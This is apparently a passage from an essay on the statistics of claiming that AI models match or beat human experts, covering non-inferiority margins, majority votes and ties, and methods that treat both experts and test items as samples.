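The experts' accuracy should also limit the margin. If experts score 96%, a model that scores 5 points lower makes more than twice as many errors, 9 per 100 items compared with 4. In the management study, the editors' majority vote scored 41.6%, where random guessing would score 25%. A 10-point margin would be far too large there, because a model 10 points worse than the vote would keep only 40% of its advantage over guessing.

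Drug researchers who compare a new drug with an established one often set the margin so that the new drug must keep a certain fraction, such as half, of the established drug's benefit over a placebo. Requiring a model to keep half of the editors' advantage over guessing would give a margin of 8.3 points. This is still somewhat arbitrary, but it prevents a model that is little better than guessing from counting as a match for experts.

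Careless measurement also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas it makes superiority harder to show. Suppose each item has two possible answers and the answer key is wrong on a random 20% of items. Every true difference in accuracy then shrinks to 60% of its size, so a model that is 8 points worse than the experts will appear to be 4.8 points worse, just inside a 5-point margin. Claims that a model matches experts therefore require a particularly reliable answer key.

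### Margins in studies of radiologists

Medical researchers have used non-inferiority tests to evaluate AI for several years. In 2019, Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI system for reading mammograms with 101 radiologists, using a margin of 0.05 on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AI system had an AUROC of 0.840 and the average radiologist 0.814, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.003 to 0.055. The lower limit was above −0.05, so the system was non-inferior, but the interval included zero, so the study didn't show that it was better.

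*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), a more recent study known as PANORAMA, used the same margin. It compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The answer key came from tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up, which reduces the risk of a false match caused by errors in the key. The AI system had an AUROC of 0.92, and the radiologists had 0.88. The margin is about 13% of the radiologists' advantage over guessing, which is much stricter than a 10-point margin would be for the management editors.

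AUROC doesn't score each patient as right or wrong, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. Studies that compare AUROCs use multi-reader methods, which also account for differences between radiologists. The margin works the same way as it does for accuracy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* counts PANORAMA among the more mature evidence for AI in this area but notes that it was a controlled reader study. PANORAMA doesn't show that using the system would lead to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

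The PANORAMA researchers planned to test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority. The AI system passed both tests, with p < 0.0001 for non-inferiority and p = 0.001 for superiority. Testing in this order doesn't require a stricter cut-off for the second test, as long as researchers claim superiority only if the model has passed the first. A study designed to show that a model is no worse than experts can therefore also test whether it is better.

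## What does a majority vote of experts measure?

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual experts, because it cancels errors that only a few of them make. A model that beats the average expert can therefore be less accurate than a vote of the same experts. How much harder the vote is to beat depends on how many experts took part, how often they make the same mistakes, and how the researchers handled ties.

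### Why a vote can beat its voters

The theory goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 analyzed groups choosing between two options. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If three experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such experts, it is right 83.7% of the time. Adding two experts changes the result only if the first three split 2 to 1 and both new experts side with the minority. When experts are usually right, the two added votes are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one.

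When voters are usually wrong on a two-way question, the same reasoning works against them. Experts who are each right 40% of the time do worse as a group, and worse still as the group grows:

| Voters | Each right 70%, independent errors | Each right 70% on average, shared errors | Each right 40%, independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 35.2% |
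| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.0% | 24.7% |

The shared-errors column assumes that a quarter of the items are misleading. Each expert is right 90% of the time on ordinary items and 10% of the time on misleading ones, which still averages 70%. Voting nearly eliminates errors on the ordinary items but makes them even more common on the misleading ones, so the majority's accuracy can't exceed 75%, however large the group is.

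Keeping experts apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, which push them toward the same answers. In the management study, every editor who rated a pitch read the same summary of 120 to 150 words. A summary that made a modest idea sound important could mislead all of them.

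The loss from shared errors can be large. The three graduate students who provided the human baseline for *MuSeToM* averaged 93.8% on its first task. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have scored at least 98.9%, but it scored only 94.3%. Either the students got many of the same items wrong, or the answer key was wrong on those items.

### The average expert, the best expert and the vote

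Voting worked far better in a study of whether people can recognize AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five experienced users of language models read 300 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. The study also tested automatic detectors, the best of which was a version of the commercial program Pangram.

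| | Errors on 300 articles | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vote of the five experts | 1 | 99.7% |
| Best automatic detector | 5 | 98.3% |
| Most accurate expert | 12 | 96.0% |
| Average expert | 28 | 90.7% |
| Least accurate expert | 64 | 78.7% |

The detector made fewer errors than the average expert and fewer than the best one, but more than the experts' majority vote. "Better than human experts" could refer to any of these three comparisons. The detector's deficit against the vote isn't significant either. The results for each batch of articles imply that only the vote was right on five articles and only the detector was right on one, which gives a mid-p value of 0.125.

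A majority vote can hide an individual expert's weakness. One batch included 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-Pro model had written under instructions designed to evade detection. The least accurate expert recognized none of them, but the majority vote was correct on all 30 because the other four experts rarely missed one. If the five experts had made their errors independently, at the rates each showed in each batch, we would expect their vote to be wrong between one and two times in total. It was wrong once, so voting gave essentially the full benefit that Condorcet's theory predicts.

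The panel was also unusually strong. Russell and colleagues began with five people, four of whom rarely or never used language models for writing and were right only about 52% of the time. The fifth was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. A majority vote of five people who are each right 52% of the time would be right only about 54% of the time, even if their errors were independent. The near-perfect vote came from carefully chosen readers, so it is weak evidence of how well readers in general would do.

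Medical studies also find that pooling opinions helps, though it doesn't always beat the best individual. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) compared several ways of combining radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. All of them, including a simple majority, caught more cancers and recalled fewer healthy patients than single radiologists did, and the combined readings outperformed even the best radiologist. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses. Groups as small as two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields.

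But *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), a study of spine images, found that groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is above their average accuracy of 70% but well below the best expert's 90%.

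*Making better decisions in groups* (2017), a review of research on group decisions, recommends giving more reliable people more weight. For independent voters on a two-way question, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the strong expert and 0.41 for each of the others. The strong expert then outvotes the other two combined, so the group is right 90% of the time.

Researchers need items outside the test set to identify the best expert or decide how to weight the votes. If the 48 management editors all had a true accuracy of 36.2% and each rated eight pitches, the luckiest would probably get at least six right, or 75%, which is higher than the ensemble's accuracy. A model could therefore score below the top-scoring expert even if all the experts were equally good.

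### Votes among several answers

With more than two options, voting can improve accuracy even when each voter is right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that if each independent voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely winner. Its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

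This can take many voters. In one of their examples, each voter chooses the right answer 40% of the time and the three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The right answer is the sole winner 51.2% of the time with 11 voters and 77.0% of the time with 51. If the probabilities are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the right answer is the sole winner only 21.4% of the time with 11 voters. That is lower than the 26% accuracy of a single voter, because many votes end in a tie.

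Ties matter even more in very small panels. Consider three independent experts choosing among four tiers, each right 36.2% of the time like the average management editor, with their errors spread evenly over the other tiers. The right tier wins 29.8% of the time, a wrong tier wins 34.9% of the time, and all three experts disagree 35.2% of the time. The accuracy of their vote depends on how researchers treat these disagreements:

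- If they count ties as wrong, the vote is right 29.8% of the time, which is worse than one expert.
- If they pick one of the tied answers at random, it is right 39.6% of the time, slightly better than one expert.
- If they drop the ties, it is right on 46.1% of the remaining items.

The experts and their answers are identical in all three cases.

### What the editors' vote adds

The editors' real vote was right on 41.6% of untied pitches, compared with 36.2% for the average editor on all pitches. Some of this 5.4-point difference may come from leaving out the tied pitches, which could be harder.

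The vote also fell short of the 46.1% expected from three independent experts. This estimate is a reasonable guide because at least 92 of the 120 pitches had exactly three ratings. With independent experts, we would expect ties on 35% of pitches and wrong winners on 35%, but the editors tied on 26% and chose a wrong winner on 43%. The editors may have agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One possible reason is that the experts' vote favored the two middle tiers, as Gong and colleagues report, although chance may explain part of the difference.

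The editors nevertheless agreed very little overall. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between several raters. It is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The editors' kappa was 0.047. If they had used all four tiers equally often, that kappa would mean two editors agreed on about 28.5% of pitches, compared with 25% by chance.

Such low agreement is about what we should expect from editors who are right 36.2% of the time, and doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, two editors would agree on 26.7% of pitches, for a kappa of 0.02. Low agreement is a problem for anyone relying on one editor, but it can help a vote, since people who make different mistakes can correct each other.

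Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was higher at 0.307. Gong and colleagues conclude that the experts roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. A majority vote ignores this rough agreement because it treats "strong" and "limited" as equally different from "exceptional".

### The 31 tied pitches

The study's headline gap of 17.6 points compares a model's score on all 120 pitches with the editors' score on the 89 where their vote wasn't tied. We can work out how much such a mismatch matters for the ensemble, which got 73 of the 120 pitches right. It was right on 56 of the 89 untied pitches (62.9%), and therefore on 17 of the 31 tied ones (54.8%). The editors' vote was right on 37 of the untied pitches, and its score on the tied ones depends on the rule for settling ties.

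The most generous rule for the editors would count all 31 ties as correct, giving them 68 right answers out of 120. The ensemble's accuracy gain would shrink to 5/120, or 4.2 percentage points. The ensemble would lose its advantage on the 17 ties it got right, and the editors would gain one on the 14 it got wrong. The discordant pitches would then split 32 to 27, with a mid-p value of about 0.52, far from significant.

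The harshest rule is to count every tie as an error by the editors. They would still have 37 right answers, but out of 120, and the gain would be 36/120, or 30 points. The discordant pitches would split 49 to 13.

| Treatment of ties | Pitches | Editors' accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit the editors with every tie | 120 | 56.7% | 60.8% | 4.2 |
| Exclude ties | 89 | 41.6% | 62.9% | 21.3 |
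| Break ties at random, with a quarter right | 120 | 37.3% | 60.8% | 23.5 |
| Count ties as wrong | 120 | 30.8% | 60.8% | 30.0 |

The 4.2 and 30.0 are bounds on the gain for these 120 pitches, however the ties are settled. They aren't a confidence interval, because they don't include the uncertainty about new pitches. For the best single model, which got 71 pitches right, the bounds are 2.5 and 28.3 points.

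The lower bound is very pessimistic. A three-way tie contains at most one right answer, so picking at random is right at most a third of the time. Even if every tie were between two answers and one of them was always right, random picking would give the editors only about 15 or 16 more right answers, and the ensemble would still lead by 17.1 points. For the lead to lose significance, the editors would need to get about 21 of the 31 ties right, assuming these were spread evenly over the pitches the ensemble got right and wrong. Ties are unlikely to explain the ensemble's lead, though they make its size less certain.

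The difference between the two sets of pitches also affects a significance claim in the paper's main text. Gong and colleagues report that each of the four fine-tuned models scored significantly above the experts' vote, with p-values below 0.005 from a binomial test. That test treats the vote's 41.6% as exact, although it is an estimate from only 89 pitches. An unpaired test that allows for uncertainty in both scores gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the weakest model, which scored 55.0%. McNemar's test for the ensemble avoids this problem because it compares the ensemble and the vote on the same 89 pitches.

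### Choosing a rule for ties

Gong and colleagues excluded ties because breaking them at random would add noise. The concern is fair, since with 31 ties the editors' score would typically move by about 2 points from one random run to another. But excluding ties limits the comparison to pitches where this particular panel had a favorite.

It also makes the set of items depend on the panel's size. When the researchers kept only the 38 experts who averaged at least a minute per pitch, the number of untied pitches fell from 89 to 68. The remaining experts may have been more careful, but their vote was right on only 39.7% of those pitches.

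Giving tied votes partial credit keeps every item without adding noise. If one of two tied answers is right, the vote gets half a point, and if one of three is right, it gets a third. This equals the average score from breaking the tie at random many times. Fractional scores call for the paired bootstrap or the randomization test.

A fixed rule can also settle ties. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023) orders tied diagnoses by type, with disorders ahead of findings. Gong and colleagues used alphabetical order when a general-purpose model's eight answers to a pitch had no single winner. Anyone can reproduce such a rule, but it favors some answers for no good reason. In alphabetical order, for example, "strong" comes last and can never win a tie.

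For ordered categories such as the four tiers, the median is a more natural choice. If three editors rate a pitch exceptional, strong and limited, the median is strong. When two of three editors agree, the median is the answer they share, so it matches the majority vote on every untied item and settles every three-way tie. The median would have used the editors' rough agreement about quality. Panels with an even number of members can still need another rule.

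Counting ties as wrong makes sense only if failing to decide is as bad as deciding wrongly, as it might be for a committee that must act at once. Otherwise, it makes the experts look worse, and the model look better, than any of the other rules would.

Partial credit is the best default for unordered answers, and the median is the best default for ordered ones. Researchers should choose their rule in advance and report how many items were tied and how many of those the model got right, so that readers can calculate the bounds.

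### Panel size and the junior researchers

A larger panel is usually harder to beat, so two majority votes are comparable only if similar numbers of people cast them. The management study also had a panel of 174 junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, who gave each pitch an average of about 21 ratings. Individually they were right 31.7% of the time, but their majority vote was right on 40.8% of 103 untied pitches, almost the same as the editors' 41.6%.

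The juniors had more than six times as many ratings per pitch as the editors, so the similar scores may not mean that juniors judge research ideas about as well as editors. To make the comparison fairer, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of junior ratings with panels the size of the editors'. The average accuracy of the junior vote fell to 36.1%, 5.5 points below the editors' vote. The editors' score alone has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so this gap isn't strong evidence that editors are better. Gong and colleagues say the check removes a "junior advantage", but the juniors' vote was already slightly behind before the check.

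The junior results also give some idea of how a larger panel of editors might have done. Increasing the number of ratings per pitch from about three to about 21 raised the accuracy of the juniors' majority vote by 4.7 points. If the editors' vote improved by the same amount, its accuracy would reach about 46%, still far below the ensemble's 62.9%. The ensemble beat the full junior vote by 21.4 points on 103 pitches, nearly the same margin as over the editors.

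The juniors gained much less from voting than independent voters would have, because adding more people can't fix mistakes that most of them share. By a rough calculation, a vote among 21 independent people who are each right 31.7% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong tiers, would be right on a little over half of the untied pitches.

### Should one model face a whole panel?

A majority vote combines several experts' answers per item, while the model often gives only one. Whether this is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. If a hospital has three doctors vote on each scan and wants to replace them with a model, their vote is the right baseline. If one doctor normally reads each scan, the average doctor is the right baseline, and a model that scores below the vote might still improve on current practice.

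Comparing one model with a panel can also understate what AI could do for the same money, because someone who can afford a panel of experts can easily afford many answers from models. The five readers in the study of AI-written text cost about $14 per article, while Gong and colleagues estimate that their smallest fine-tuned model can rate 100 pitches for a tenth of a cent.

Models that make the same mistakes gain little from being combined. Any two of the four fine-tuned management models gave the same answer on 63% to 71% of pitches. Their individual accuracies ranged from 55.0% to 59.2%, and averaging their probabilities gave an accuracy of 60.0%. The 11 general-purpose models gained more. Their average accuracy was 31.1%, and their vote was right on 38.6% of the 114 pitches where it was not tied. The editors' vote had similar accuracy on the pitches where it was not tied.

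In the management study, the best single fine-tuned model beats the average editor, and the two-model ensemble beats the editors' vote. If the scores were closer, a single model could beat a single expert and still lose to a panel of experts.

### When to use a vote

The best argument for a majority vote is that it removes some of the noise in individual judgments. An expert may be tired, misread a question or lack experience with one type of case. A model may beat the average expert partly because of these weaknesses, so beating the vote of a good panel is a harder test.

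A majority vote may not reflect how experts decide in practice. Journal editors, for example, don't usually decide by counting the separate opinions of three people who have never discussed the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion lets group members share what each of them knows, but it can also make their judgments more alike. A vote without discussion could therefore understate how well a real committee would do, or overstate it if one persuasive member would have talked the others into a wrong answer.

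A small panel can also be a weak opponent. Each pitch had about three ratings, so it would be misleading to call the editors' vote the collective judgment of 48 editors.

Researchers should normally report the average expert's score alongside the majority vote's, and choose which one the main claim depends on before seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, asks developers to describe who provided the human baseline, how they were recruited and how they performed. It notes that some reports call a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise involved. Readers also need to know how many experts voted on each item, because a majority vote could come from three people or thirty.

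## Would a different group of experts change the result?

McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap, as researchers usually run them, support a conclusion only about the experts who took part. To draw a conclusion about experts in general, researchers have to treat the experts as a sample, as they already do the test items. A model's lead that looks secure against one panel can then become uncertain.

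### Five experts and 200 items

Suppose a model and five experts answer the same 200 items. The model scores 80%, and the experts score 62%, 70%, 74%, 78% and 86%, so the model beats the experts' average of 74% by 6 percentage points. On each item, we can subtract the experts' average score from the model's score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error of the 6-point gain is $0.40/\sqrt{200}$, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. The model appears to be better than the average expert.

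But five other members of the same profession might have averaged 70% or 79%. The five experts' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so the choice of experts alone gives their average a standard error of $8.9/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.0$ points. That is more than the 2.8 points in the interval, which doesn't account for the choice of experts because every resample of the items contains the same five people.

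The narrower interval is correct if the comparison concerns only these five radiologists, for example because they are the only ones at a hospital that is considering the model. It is too narrow to support a paper's claim that its model "outperforms experts", because that claim is about the whole profession.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced the reverse of this problem decades ago. When they tested whether, say, people read one type of word faster than another, their statistics allowed for the choice of people but not the choice of words, so a result could depend on a few unusual words. Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about a language must treat both participants and words as samples.

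Running one test across people and another across words isn't enough. Each test produces an $F$ statistic, which is larger when the evidence for a difference is stronger. Clark combined the two as

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

With 20 people and 20 matched pairs of words, each $F$ must exceed about 4.4 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If both are 5, both tests are significant, but the combined value is 2.5, below the 4.1 required for significance. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, a test that allowed for variation among only the people or only the words had a type I error rate at least ten times the intended rate. Clark's combined test, however, was very conservative when the words varied little or when the effect was similar for everyone.

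*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post, extends the problem beyond language to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems. Comparisons of models with experts usually have the reverse problem, because they account for the choice of items but not the choice of people.

### Treating the human score as a known constant

A more serious mistake is to treat the human score as if it had no uncertainty. Gong and colleagues did this in their main text when they used a binomial test to compare each fine-tuned model with the editors' majority vote.

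A binomial test suits a comparison with random guessing, because the 25% expected from guessing is known exactly, but the editors' 41.6% is only an estimate. The weakest fine-tuned model beat the editors' vote by 13.4 points. The binomial test gives this lead a standard error of 4.5 points, which covers only the uncertainty in the model's score. Including the uncertainty in the editors' score raises the standard error to 6.9 points, so the lead falls from 3.0 standard errors to 1.9, just short of significance.

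The omission also makes false positives more common. Suppose the model and the vote both had a true accuracy of 41.6%, and their scores were unrelated. A binomial test with a cut-off of 0.05 would then give a false positive about 20% of the time. Testing the model on more pitches would raise that rate, because it would shrink the only uncertainty the test includes.

McNemar's test avoids this error, but neither test was designed to allow for the choice of editors.

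### Resampling experts and items together

The paired bootstrap needs only one more step to include the experts. For the five-expert example:

1. Draw five experts at random from the five, with replacement.
2. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, with replacement, keeping the model's score with each item.
3. Collect the drawn experts' answers to the drawn items. An expert drawn twice counts twice.
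4. Calculate the model's gain over the average of these answers, and repeat the whole procedure about 10,000 times.

The method also works if each expert answered only some of the items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a drawn expert never answered a drawn item, the resample has no data for that pair.

In the example, this raises the standard error from 2.8 to 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3.2 to 15.2 points, so the data no longer show that the model is better than the average expert in the profession.

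Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how accurate the method is. Imagine that each answer's score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the expert, an effect of the item and random noise, with variances $\sigma_X^2$, $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the last three. If there are $N$ answers in total, the true variance of their average is

$$\frac{\nu_X\sigma_X^2 + \nu_I\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}.$$

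Here $\nu_X$ is the number of answers from the same expert as a typical answer, and $\nu_I$ is the number of answers to the same item. In a complete table of five experts and 200 items, they are 200 and 5. Resampling the 1,000 answers individually would be a bad mistake, because it would in effect replace both numbers with 1. Resampling experts and items together gives approximately

$$\frac{(\nu_X+2)\sigma_X^2 + (\nu_I+2)\sigma_I^2 + 3\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}.$$

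This is too large, mainly because the procedure counts the noise three times. If an expert misreads one question, the mistake lowers both the expert's average and the item's average, and it also remains an unusual answer. The procedure varies all three. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for data of this kind. But the excess is small when each expert answers many items, each item has many answers, and experts differ from one another, as do items. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) describes the method as usually only mildly conservative, even when much of the table is empty.

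Owen's motivating data set was 100 million film ratings from Netflix, where a typical rating was for a film with about 56,200 ratings. Panels of experts are far smaller, which creates an error in the other direction. With five experts, the bootstrap understates the variance between them by a fifth, because it divides by five where the usual estimate divides by four. In the example, this understatement roughly cancels the extra noise.

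### Multi-reader methods from radiology

Radiologists have long needed to compare types of scan using a limited number of doctors, called readers. In 1995, Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published a method that treats both the readers and the patients as samples. In the original method, the same readers interpret both types of scan, but researchers can adapt it to a model by calculating the model's gain over each reader separately.

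In the example, the five gains are 18, 10, 6, 2 and −6 points. Their average is 6 and their variance $S^2$ is 80 squared points. If the gains were independent, the variance of the average would be $S^2/5$. They aren't, because all five depend on the same items and on the same model answers. A set of items that happens to suit the model raises every gain at once, and the differences between readers can't reveal this. The method therefore adds the covariance $C$ between two readers' gains that comes from sharing items, which researchers estimate from the item-level data:

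$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{r} + C} = \sqrt{\frac{80}{5} + 6.4} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

where $r$ is the number of readers and 6.4 is the covariance in this example.

The interval then uses a multiplier from a $t$ distribution instead of the normal 1.96, because five experts give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy varies across the profession. If experts' accuracies follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 8.9 points is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 5 to 26 points. The multiplier here is about 2.31, based on a formula for the degrees of freedom that Stephen Hillis later added to the method.

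| What the analysis treats as a sample | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items only | 2.8 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| Items and experts, two-way bootstrap | 4.7 | −3.2 to 15.2 |
| Items and experts, multi-reader method | 4.7 | −5.0 to 17.0 |

I would trust the last interval most with so few experts, since the bootstrap has no equivalent of the larger multiplier.

Even with an unlimited number of items, the interval would still include zero, running from about −4.5 to 16.5 points, because there would be only five experts. With 200 items and the same spread of expert accuracies, it would take about 28 experts for a 6-point gain to be significant.

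The method needs only one score for each reader, so it works for measures such as the AUROC as well as for accuracy.

### A logistic model with experts and items

A third approach is to fit a statistical model to the individual answers, with random effects for both people and items. A random effect is a separate adjustment for each person or item, treated as a draw from a wider population. Psychologists increasingly adopted these models after Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argued for them as an alternative to Clark's combined test. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) uses the same structure for website users and the advertisements they see.

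For right/wrong answers, the usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. One version for comparing an AI model with experts is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \mu + (\delta + w_i)M + (1-M)u_j + v_i,$$

where $M$ is 1 for the AI model's answers and 0 for an expert's. The skill of expert $j$ is $u_j$, and $v_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The AI model's average advantage is $\delta$, and $w_i$ lets that advantage differ between items. Without $w_i$, the analysis assumes that an item that is hard for people is equally hard for the AI model, which can make $\delta$ look more certain than it is.

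This approach makes good use of incomplete data. It could include all 384 of the editors' ratings, even those on the tied pitches. It can also account for some experts getting easier items, and researchers can add information such as an expert's years of experience.

However, the result is in log-odds, which few readers can interpret. If $\mu$ is 1.05 and $\delta$ is 0.34, the probability of a correct answer rises from 74% to 80%, but only for an expert of average skill on an item of average difficulty. To get the overall accuracy gain, researchers have to average the predicted probabilities across experts and items. The estimates can also be unstable. With three or four experts, the software may estimate that the experts don't differ at all, which removes the uncertainty that the analysis was supposed to include. An AI model that answers each item once also provides little information about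 $w_i$.

For a small panel in which everyone answers every item, the multi-reader method is simpler and easier to check. The logistic model is more useful when many experts each answer a few items.

### Would other editors have done better?

The management study is of the latter type, with 48 editors who each rated eight pitches. The editors' true accuracy seems to have varied. One editor got every pitch right, and if all 48 had a true accuracy of 36.2%, the chance of anyone doing so would be only about 1.4%. The differences could reflect skill, but an editor might also have already read some of the articles. The survey asked about this.

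Even large differences in skill among the editors would matter little for the comparison with the average editor, because there were so many editors. The ensemble scored 60.8% on all 120 pitches, 24.6 points more than the average editor. If all editors had the same true accuracy and their errors were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 5.1 points. If their true accuracies varied very widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would rise to only about 5.8 points, and the interval would be about 13 to 36 points.

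The two-way bootstrap would be noticeably too cautious here. It overstates uncertainty only slightly under some conditions, but they don't hold in this case because there were few ratings per editor and per pitch, and much of the variation was probably noise. By Owen's formula, its standard error would be about 7.1 points instead of 5.1. Even with that larger standard error, the whole interval would be more than 10 points above zero.

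The majority vote is harder to resample. An editor drawn twice would cast two votes on the same pitch, and about 5% of pitches would lose all their voters. The resampled votes would come from fewer distinct people than the real ones, which would tend to make them less accurate and make the ensemble look better by comparison.

The study's design already deals with much of this problem because a different small group of editors rated each pitch. The results therefore vary between pitches partly because of differences between editors, and McNemar's test accounts for that variation. It doesn't account for the correlation between pitches that share an editor, but that is the only part it leaves out. If the same three editors had rated all 120 pitches, the test would have included none of the variation between editors, and one weak editor could have made the vote less accurate throughout.

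Gong and colleagues recruited the editors through direct professional contact, so the editors aren't a random sample of the profession, and none of these methods can correct for that. Neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted an editor's accuracy, so a panel with more senior editors might have done no better. But a modest relationship could easily go undetected in 384 ratings.

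### More items or more ratings per item?

A related argument is that McNemar's test is unsuitable whenever people or models might answer the same item differently. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) make this argument about comparisons between two AI systems in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. They consider tasks such as rating how toxic a comment is, where human ratings serve as the answer key and both the ratings and the systems' answers vary. McNemar's test can't use this variation because it needs one right/wrong score for each system on each item.

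One simulation study used test sets of 1,000 items, with five responses per item from each system and from the human raters. It compared the p-values from six ways of resampling a single test set with the true p-value, which could be calculated because the data were simulated. Resampling the items and keeping all five responses worked best overall. When the two systems differed only slightly, this method came within 0.002 of the true p-value with the most suitable measure of performance. Using only the first response to each item gave p-values that were off by at least 0.06, enough to turn a clearly significant result into a non-significant one.

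This is a good reason to keep every response, but it doesn't make McNemar's test invalid for comparing a model with experts. Here, the model's and experts' answers are both scored against a separate answer key. If the model and an expert each give a fresh answer to every new item, the split of discordant items already reflects the variation in those answers. The test's limitations are that it reduces several answers per item to one and assumes that the items are independent, which isn't quite true when the same expert answers many of them.

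Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, extended the simulations to study how researchers should divide a fixed budget between items and ratings per item. In their January 2026 revision, they conclude that the 5 to 10 ratings per item considered generous today are often too few. The best division depended on the measure. When they measured the average distance between a system's answers and the human ratings, fewer items with more ratings worked better, sometimes with as many as 100 ratings each. When they counted the items on which one system came closer to the human ratings than the other, more items with fewer ratings worked better.

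The advice to collect many ratings doesn't carry over to a comparison with the average expert on items that have a separate answer key. Suppose there are $n$ items with $k$ expert answers each. The variance of the gain is then

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is how much the model's true advantage varies between items and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise in a single expert's answer. With a fixed total of $nk$ answers, the second term stays the same however researchers divide them, while the first shrinks as they add items. The best choice is therefore one answer per item. If the 384 ratings in the management study had covered 384 pitches instead of 120, the standard error of the gain over the average editor would have been about 3.5 points instead of 5.1. The situation in the simulations was different because the ratings were the answer key,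 so extra ratings made the key itself more accurate.

However, with only one answer per item, researchers cannot take a majority vote or measure how often experts agree. The calculation also leaves out differences in skill between experts, which researchers can only average out by recruiting more experts. Homan and colleagues also leave out these differences by treating ratings as anonymous, though they acknowledge that real ratings depend on who gave them.

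### Testing the model against each expert

Researchers can compare the model with each expert separately and count how many it beats, instead of averaging the experts. In 2019, Titus Brinker and colleagues tested a neural network and 157 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals on 100 images of skin lesions, 20 of which showed melanoma. The network did better than 136 of the dermatologists. On average, the dermatologists recognized 74.1% of the melanomas and correctly recognized 60.0% of the moles as harmless. When the researchers set the network to recognize the same share of melanomas, it correctly recognized 86.5% of the moles as harmless.

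The count of 136 is more informative than an average about how the network compares with the profession, because it shows that some dermatologists still did better. But the 157 comparisons aren't independent, because everyone saw the same 100 images. If these happened to suit the network, it would have gained an advantage over all the dermatologists at once. With only 20 melanomas, a single image also changes a dermatologist's detection rate by 5 points, so some of the 136 may have been unlucky and some of the other 21 lucky.

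A stricter approach is to run McNemar's test against each expert, with a correction for the number of tests. In the five-expert example, if 30% of the items are discordant in each comparison, the model is significantly better than the two weakest experts and not significantly different from the other three. This describes the panel well, but the number of significant wins depends on the number of items as well as on the model. This approach would be useless for the management editors, because with eight pitches each, few of them would have the six discordant items that the exact test requires.

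Calderon, Reichart and Dror developed a more formal version in 2025, the alternative annotator test, for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators (people who label data). It needs at least three annotators and no answer key:

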